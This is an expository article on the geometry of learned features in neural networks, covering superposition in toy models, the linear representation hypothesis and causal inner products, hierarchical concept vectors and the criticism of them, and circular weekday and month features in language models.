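# The geometry of learned features in neural networks

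## How can a network represent more features than it has dimensions?

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network has learned to represent, such as "this text is French" or "there is a curve in this part of the image". Research on the geometry of learned features studies how the network arranges these features internally. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each input. In a language model, it produces one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A list of m numbers is also a point in an m-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions, angles and shapes.

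Some layers apply a non-linear function to each coordinate of the activation separately. In this literature the function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each coordinate of such a layer is called a neuron. Because the function acts along the axes, a feature may well line up with one of them. By contrast, the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special status. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and its residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this vector, and the surrounding weights to match, would leave the network's behavior unchanged.

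A direction can carry meaning in both kinds of space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presents the general idea as a formula. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the values of the features present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way.

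An old way to find directions in a cloud of activations is principal component analysis. It picks the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that, and so on. In m dimensions it can return at most m directions, all perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lifts both restrictions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, usually plus a constant vector. Each entry z_i is a latent, d_i is that latent's direction, and the whole set of directions, often many times larger than m, is the dictionary. Training lowers the loss

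‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty. Every active latent adds to it, so minimising the loss favours explanations that use few latents. The constant λ sets how much accuracy can be traded for a sparser explanation.

Researchers looked for more feature directions than dimensions because many neurons in vision networks respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are called polysemantic. Some others respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout, but Elhage and colleagues thought such neurons were rare in large language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons appear because there are more useful features than neurons. The network gives the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so each neuron helps represent many features. Only m directions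 can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with m.

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether real neurons show superposition at all, and neurons that respond to several features do not prove the hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie on the two axes of a plane and the pair is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and so do not overlap.

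### A network small enough to inspect

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made some up. Each input in their experiment is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to get it back:

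h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i·W_j. For two different features, it measures how strongly an active feature j affects the reading of feature i, an effect called interference. The bias b shifts each reading by a fixed amount. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

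One run used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. It compared a ReLU model with a linear model, the same network without the ReLU. At every sparsity, the linear model gave the five most important features perpendicular directions, as principal component analysis would, and output the average value for the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by placing pairs in exactly opposite directions, starting with the less important features. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first, but at high sparsity all features shared dimensions. A larger run with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern.

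### Why the interference is affordable

For the linear model, earlier theory gives the loss in a form that explains the result:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

Giving feature i a vector of length 1 removes its part of the left-hand sum. Any overlap between two vectors, positive or negative, adds to the right-hand sum. The two sums balance so that storing more than m features never gives a lower total than storing only m.

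A ReLU can remove the interference caused by a negative overlap between features. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The interference part of the loss is then Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)². With zero bias, a negative overlap adds nothing to this sum, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. For example, take two features in one dimension with directions +1 and −1. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and raw readings of 0.8 and −0.8, so the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0).

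Sparsity makes such collisions rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the error of the opposite pair for features that are either 0 or 1 and active with probability p. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. The opposite pair gives 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Without the ReLU, even the best decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. Collisions also stay rare with more features, if the features are sparse enough. With 20 features, each active 1% of the time, 82% of inputs contain no active feature, 17% contain exactly one, and fewer than 2% contain two or more.

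A negative bias reduces the error from small positive overlaps. Put five unit vectors in a plane at 72° from each other and activate one of them with value 1. Its two neighbours each get a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31, and the two vectors on the far side get −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. With no bias, the squared error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. A bias of −0.1 lowers the false readings to 0.21 and the true one to 0.9, and the error falls to about 0.10. The bias adds no error on an empty input, because the ReLU turns −0.1 into zero. Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases like this in the trained networks, with somewhat longer vectors to make up for the lost signal.

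### Fractions of a dimension

To see how features share space, the group defined the share of a dimension that feature i gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a feature that the network does not represent has D = 0. When two unit vectors point in opposite directions, each projects fully onto the other's line, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each vector has two others at 72° (squared cosine 0.095) and two at 144° (squared cosine 0.655), so D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

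Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, rather than falling smoothly from 1 towards 0. The shares of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions used | Share of each |
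|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how points that repel each other settle on a sphere. This is because, when all stored features have length 1 and equal importance, training only has to minimise an energy that depends on how close the points are. A network with 30 dimensions splits the space into perpendicular blocks and puts a small shape in each, rather than forming one large 30-dimensional shape, so features in different blocks don't interfere with each other. For example, a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it store five features in three dimensions. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension, and each feature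 in the pair gets 1/2.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) connected these shapes by proving that features in the toy model must form tight frames when they use all the available capacity. A tight frame is a set of vectors that covers its block of space evenly in every direction. For unit vectors in a tight frame, each vector's share is the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors, as in the table.

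Features form a perfectly regular shape only if they are identical. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments use toy features that occur independently of one another, unlike the features of words and images. Elhage and colleagues did try a few small cases in which features always or never occurred together. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. Those that always occurred together became perpendicular where there was room and lay side by side where there was not, and with even less room they merged into one direction. The researchers wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected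 superposition itself to carry over but had much more doubt about the geometry, which they described as seeming "too elegant to be true".

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy network but replaced the invented data with text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". For each chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They trained the same ReLU network as in the 2022 experiments on about 1.6 million of these lists. Each word is a feature, so the true features are still known, but they now co-occur as words do in real text.

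Interference can help when features tend to occur together. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so interference from one tends to move the network's estimate of the other in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. For example, their network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the test chunks that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words make the reconstruction better than when the word appears alone. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppress the false signal, as in the 2022 model.

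The paper defines a feature as being in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The opposite pair of independent features is in non-linear superposition. In one network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5 for the accuracy score, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition.

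Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both favour linear superposition. A network that uses a ReLU to keep n features apart needs n vectors of roughly unit length, so its squared weights add up to about n. Projecting the data onto its m main directions of variation, as principal component analysis does, needs squared weights that add up to only m. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

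Month names in the Wikipedia data formed such a circle too. January occurs more often near February and December than near August, and the raw word counts, plotted along their two main directions of variation, already lie on a ring. The learned directions formed the same ring, and a linear decoder recovered the months with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Related words also formed clusters, and researchers have seen similar patterns in language models. Neither pattern resembles a pentagon or an antiprism, so the 2022 shapes seem to result from using independent, equally important features.

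It is less certain how far this explanation applies to language models, because the network in these experiments only copies its input, which doesn't preserve word order. The results show that correlations are enough to produce circles and clusters, but not that they do so in a model that predicts text. Prieto and colleagues also note that networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) form circles even though no two inputs are correlated. They attribute this to the network representing sines and cosines, which it needs for its calculation.

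### How many features fit

The toy experiments show that a network can store more than one feature per dimension, but not how many more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derived limits on this number in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They consider a layer with m dimensions that stores n features, at most k of which are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. A fixed linear readout must recover every feature to within an error ε on every such input. Linear recovery matters because the next layer of a network begins with a linear step and can directly use only what such a step can pick out.

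A width m of order k² log n is enough to represent n features when at most k are active at once. If any two of the unit-length feature directions have a dot product smaller than ε/k, the total leak into any reading stays below k × ε/k = ε. Random directions overlap this little once m is of order log n divided by the square of the allowed overlap, which is k² log n / ε². The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but the required width grows with the square of the number active at once. Garg and colleagues also proved that a linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k), so no other arrangement of directions can do much better. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a non-linear decoding algorithm can work with a width of order k log(n/k).

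Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout does not improve the order of the bound. This is consistent with the toy model, where the ReLU was essential, because the two results measure success differently. The opposite pair works on average because its failures are rare, whereas the bound applies to readouts that must succeed on every combination of k features. Shi and colleagues also note that average accuracy under a particular distribution of features can behave differently from the worst case.

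Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires the readout to succeed only with high probability for a given set of active features. If the directions are random, a width of order k log n is then enough, where n is the number of features and k is the number active at once. The k interference terms in a reading have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √k, whereas in the worst case they all have the same sign. For a million features with 20 active at once, an error tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. The worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues, with a 1% chance that the random directions overlap too much, gives about 103,000.

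Neither number describes a trained network. Vompa's guarantee assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, but the directions in the Wikipedia experiment closely followed co-occurrence. Leaks between such features may not cancel out, and they hurt when they push the readings the wrong way.

The worst-case analysis also shows that features need not be stored in nearly perpendicular directions. A linear readout has its own direction for each feature, which can differ from the direction in which the network stores it. Low interference requires each feature's readout direction to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage directions are almost the same and the readout still works, but this requires long vectors. If all storage and readout vectors have lengths close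 to 1, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

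## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction, and do the angles carry meaning?

Researchers choose the space and know every feature in a toy network, so the meaning of "nearly perpendicular" is clear. In a language model, it is harder to say which angles matter, or even what makes a concept such as gender a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) formalizes both questions.

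They consider only the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), the activation after the final layer. The model also stores a word vector γ(y) for every word (strictly, every token) y that could come next. The probability of y is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ_w exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(w))

This formula, the softmax, turns the dot products into positive numbers that add up to 1.

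In this framework, a concept is anything about the output that can vary while everything else stays fixed. It is defined by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, as man/woman, king/queen and actor/actress do for the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed into both languages at once.

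### Three senses of "linear"

Researchers had been using "linear" in three senses. In the subspace sense, a concept is linear if differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) all point the same way. In the measurement sense, it is linear if a linear probe, a weighted sum of the context vector's coordinates, predicts the concept's value. In the intervention sense, it is linear if adding a fixed steering vector to the context vector changes the concept without changing others.

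The subspace sense leads directly to the measurement sense. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all the male–female differences are positive multiples of one direction γ̄_W, then γ̄_W is a probe for every pair, up to a scale factor.

Steering generally needs a different vector, λ̄_W. Adding it to the context's representation shifts the log-odds of concept W in proportion to λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W, and the log-odds of another concept Z in proportion to λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z. To increase W without affecting causally separable concepts, λ̄_W must have a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a zero dot product with γ̄_Z for every such concept Z. Garg and colleagues' capacity bounds contain a similar distinction between the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it out.

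### Training does not fix the angles

It is tempting to take the ordinary angle between the gender direction and the French direction and ask whether it is 90°. But take any invertible matrix A, and replace every word vector γ with Aγ and every context vector λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The dot products stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

So every probability and the training loss stay the same, but the angles can change. For example, a matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the angle between them from 90° to 45°. The directions for gender and language could therefore be perpendicular in one model but not in another with identical outputs.

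Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as an inner product γᵀMγ′, a generalised dot product with its own lengths and angles, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Because perpendicularity is part of the definition, the only thing left to test is whether a single matrix M achieves it for many concepts at once. Such a product also links the two kinds of direction through λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, because Mγ̄_W has a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a zero dot product with every separable γ̄_Z, as steering requires.

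To find M, suppose a d-dimensional space has d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. If G is the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled to length 1 under M, then GᵀMG = I, the identity matrix, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The next step needs an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a word at random from the list of all words, learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, λ̄_iᵀγ and λ̄_jᵀγ are uncorrelated for separable concepts i and j. Because λ̄_i = Mγ̄_i, this makes the matrix GᵀM Cov(γ) MG diagonal, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Calling the diagonal matrix D⁻¹ and substituting for M gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. With D = I, the right-hand side is GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the causal inner product becomes

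⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The choice D = I does not follow from the argument. The entries of D⁻¹ are the variances of the concept readings across the vocabulary, so setting D = I assumes that these variances are equal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, which leaves d free parameters.

The formula solves the problem of the arbitrary matrix, because replacing γ with Aγ turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel. Using the formula is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening subtracts the vectors' mean and multiplies them by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in every direction.

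### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. They collected between 4 and 63 word pairs for each of 27 concepts. Most of the concepts came from a standard set of word analogies, such as verb to past tense. Four were translations between languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each pair, they checked whether the difference between the two words' vectors pointed the same way as the average difference for the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the differences aligned with this average much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as bus/seats.

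Beating random pairs is a fairly weak test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vector arithmetic on GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% of those in the set Park and colleagues used.

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, and most exceptions made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the translations. Capitalisation overlapped with every translation except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish share their capitalisation rules while German capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts perpendicular in LLaMA-2, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many others. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from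 Google, the causal inner product still captured meaning in this way, but the ordinary dot product did not.

The directions also worked as probes and steering vectors. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. In the best-known steering example, the text is "Long live the" and the most likely next word is "king". Adding 0.2 times the male⇒female steering vector made "queen" the most likely. At 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five, and "lady", "woman" and "women" had entered. After steering, the most likely next word for "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" was "woman", followed by "queen".

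However, steering at the last step is a limited test. The added vector shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount for every text, and that amount depends only on the word vectors. The result confirms that the word vectors line up, but it doesn't show how earlier layers use gender.

### From directions to hierarchies

Many features have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore define a feature by the set of words that have it. They also require that adding the animal vector to the context make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words.

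This requirement gives the vector a length as well as a direction. If "cat" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "dog", adding the vector would favour "cat" over "dog". So all animal words must have the same dot product with it. All other words must share a lower value, which we can set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. The vector then ends at the point where the animal words project onto its line.

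Once vectors have lengths, subtracting them makes sense, and bird − mammal is the direction that shifts the output from mammals to birds. The category {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the four vectors as its corners. If the model can produce every combination of probabilities for the four, the polytope is a simplex, which with four corners is a tetrahedron.

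A hierarchy becomes a set of right angles. The vector mammal − animal separates mammals from the other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between those two groups, so

animal ⊥ mammal − animal

The animal vector is perpendicular to bird − mammal for the same reason. Each step down the tree adds a new perpendicular part, so the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector and should have a clearly positive cosine.

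The group tested these predictions with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific meanings. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that have at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary, and repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3 8B. They estimated each vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds a direction along which a concept's words have values close to each other and far from those of other words.

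In one test, they estimated the vectors from 70% of each concept's words. The other 30% projected close to the predicted point, and random words projected close to zero. In another, they added the plant⇒animal direction to the context. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by an average of only −0.06. That second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the log-odds for individual word pairs did change, in both directions. In a third test, the cosine between each parent vector and the corresponding child − parent vector was close to zero with whitening but not without it.

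### Right angles from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that these right angles appear almost everywhere. They first argued this in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), then at greater length in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on lists of emotion words and found that joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, gave the same right angles and polytopes. Animal categories did too when the word vectors came from an untrained model.

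High dimension explains much of this. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, with n = 2,048, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.022 in size, which puts the angle within about 1.3° of a right angle. Whitening also contributes. Whitened word vectors vary equally in every direction, so they form a tight frame, like the features in the toy model. If their lengths are similar, this alone makes the root-mean-square cosine between them about 0.022, whatever the words mean. The polytopes are even more likely to arise by chance. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane, so almost any four categories form a tetrahedron.

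Golechha and colleagues also show that an invented hierarchy can satisfy the theorem. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular unit vectors a to f. Call the first three tokens "bleggs", with vector a + b + c, and the first one a "lant", with vector a. As printed, the example fails, because the dot product of blegg with lant − blegg is 1 − 3 = −2. It works if the lant vector is 3a, and Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires that ratio. With this correction, the right angle comes entirely from one set of tokens lying inside another.

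Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, which is ten times the random level and positive, as the theory predicts for two kinds of emotion. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the ICLR 2025 version added several.

One of the new controls replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine moved far from zero, which the paper presented as evidence that high dimension alone does not produce the right angles. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial, and a short calculation supports them. If a child vector c and a random vector r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, so unrelated vectors give a large negative cosine automatically.

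Shuffling the word vectors among the words was more informative. When every word was included, the right angles remained after shuffling, because the words for "mammal" are still a subset of the words for "animal", as in the six-token example. This confirms the critics' point for the original experiment. The group then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The shuffled vectors now had cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the unshuffled vectors stayed near zero.

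So part of the hierarchy result still holds. Nested sets alone cannot produce a pass on the 70% control, and shuffled vectors cannot pass the test on held-out words. Both results show that trained word vectors share a component with other words of the same category. The polytopes have much weaker support, since almost any set of categories produces them. The perpendicularity of separable concepts under the causal inner product is also weak evidence, because whitening and high dimension already make it likely.

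### Hierarchy from word counts

Even if the hierarchy is real, a model may not need a special mechanism to create it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They observe that words close together in WordNet co-occur more. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more than with "organism". They measure co-occurrence by a quantity close to log(P_ij / P_iP_j), where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual frequencies. On average, this quantity falls roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet tree. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve drops to 29% of its previous value with each step.

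Earlier theory showed that word2vec, a simple method for learning word embeddings, builds its vectors from the main eigenvectors of this table of co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart calculated these eigenvectors for a balanced tree in which each branch splits in two. Swapping the two halves of a branch leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can either depend on depth alone or contrast the two halves of one branch. The strongest contrasts are between the halves of the largest branches. In a tree of organisms, the first direction is nearly constant and the second separates animals from plants. Of the next two, one separates birds from fish and the other separates flowers from trees.

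Nava and Wyart checked this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The main directions of both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's word vectors matched the prediction much better than they did after shuffling. They then repeated Park and colleagues' test, with the 70% sampling, on vectors computed only from the fitted exponential curve. The parent and child − parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular, but not exactly so even without noise.

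This weakens both sides of the earlier dispute. The hierarchical pattern goes beyond what high dimension produces, but it does not show that a model arranges its concepts so that each can change independently. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful without having arisen because it is useful. Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, as the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues did for circles of months. But co-occurrence may not be the cause in a transformer, whose training their theory does not cover.

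### Beyond the last layer

All of these tests use single-token words and the final word vectors. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan, and used the map to find a direction for each parent. They tested the directions on branches left out of the maps' training data, for instance on Asia and Africa after training on the other continents, and kept only facts that the model already got right.

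In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. The edit switched the model's sport for Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer but failed to switch LeBron James's to tennis.

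The experiment supports the measurement and intervention senses of "direction" inside the network, where the softmax theorems do not apply, but it does not test the claim about right angles. The information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, rather than a single direction, and these dimensions were mostly different for different subjects.

### Which changes should the hypothesis ignore?

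Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which must specify which coordinate changes do not affect it. When activations change from h to Ah, the difference between two activations changes from v to Av, but a probe w must change to A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. So even if a steering vector and a probe are both lists of 4,096 numbers, comparing them requires an inner product. The causal inner product provides one for the final layer.

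Under this scheme, claims about constant differences, linear probes and sums of feature directions hold in any linear coordinates. Claims about angles hold only under rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform rescaling. Claims about absolute lengths hold under the same changes except rescaling. The hypothesis itself therefore doesn't involve right angles; researchers introduce them by using cosines as evidence.

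Two analyses of the same vector can also make different claims. Yao and colleagues give the example of a "refusal direction", which other researchers computed from activations on different kinds of request. The effect of adding this vector to an activation depends on the vector's length, but the effect of removing the activation's component along it depends only on the line the vector lies on.

The architecture also limits the choice. If a change of coordinates leaves the model's function unchanged, any claim about the model must still hold after the change. For example, attention compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products. In standard attention, any invertible change of coordinates for the queries, with a matching change for the keys, preserves those products, so the ordinary angle between two queries is not a property of what the model computes. This change does not affect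 the residual stream, so it does not rule out measuring angles there.

The definition of the feature matters as much as the coordinates. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong description of the feature.

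This makes the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, very hard to refute. The strong version, that all features are directions, is easier to test, and Lee and colleagues count circular representations of weekdays and months among the evidence against it.

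## Are some features circles or curves, and does the network use them?

Weekdays are a problem for the claim that all features are single directions. The week repeats, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and seven points can keep this spacing on a circle but not on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features of this kind and tested whether the models use them.

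Anyone can plot two unrelated features against each other, so the group needed a rule for when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in either of two ways. If a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), the feature is separable. They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. If a and b are never active together, the feature is a mixture. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because a dog has only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

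A circle is irreducible. For any pair of perpendicular axes, a point's position along one axis leaves at most two possible positions along the other, so the coordinates are not independent. The points also can't be divided into groups that each lie on an axis, because a straight line meets a circle at most twice.

Real activations satisfy such definitions only roughly, so the group measured two quantities. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some line. Irreducible features should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

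Engels and colleagues then revised the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features. In their multi-dimensional version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse features:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f_i is now a short list of numbers describing one irreducible feature, and the matrix V_i places it in its own small subspace. There are far more features than dimensions, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If every f_i is a single number, this is the original hypothesis.

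### Circles in GPT-2

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, but the group argued that clusters of latents should reveal a circle. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every weekday, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should instead produce many latents that point to different parts of the circle, with small angles between neighbours. The group therefore clustered latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and measured the two indices on planes spanned by the principal components.

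In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, three of the 1,000 clusters held the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in circular order. A score combining the two indices ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. The researchers had already found these clusters by eye, and another way of combining the indices ranked the months 105th, so the scores are a rough filter at best. The clearest circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active. That strength set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

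The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret in their search, and were unsure why. They might have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, or the clustering might have missed features. Multi-dimensional features might also be rare, or most of them might need more than two dimensions.

### Arithmetic on a circle

To test whether models use the circles, the group gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". On a circle, this kind of addition is a rotation. The days are 360/7 ≈ 51° apart, so adding two days is a turn of 2 × 360/7 ≈ 103°. The same turn takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

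Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, even though its activations contain the circles. Finding a circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't show whether the model can calculate with it.

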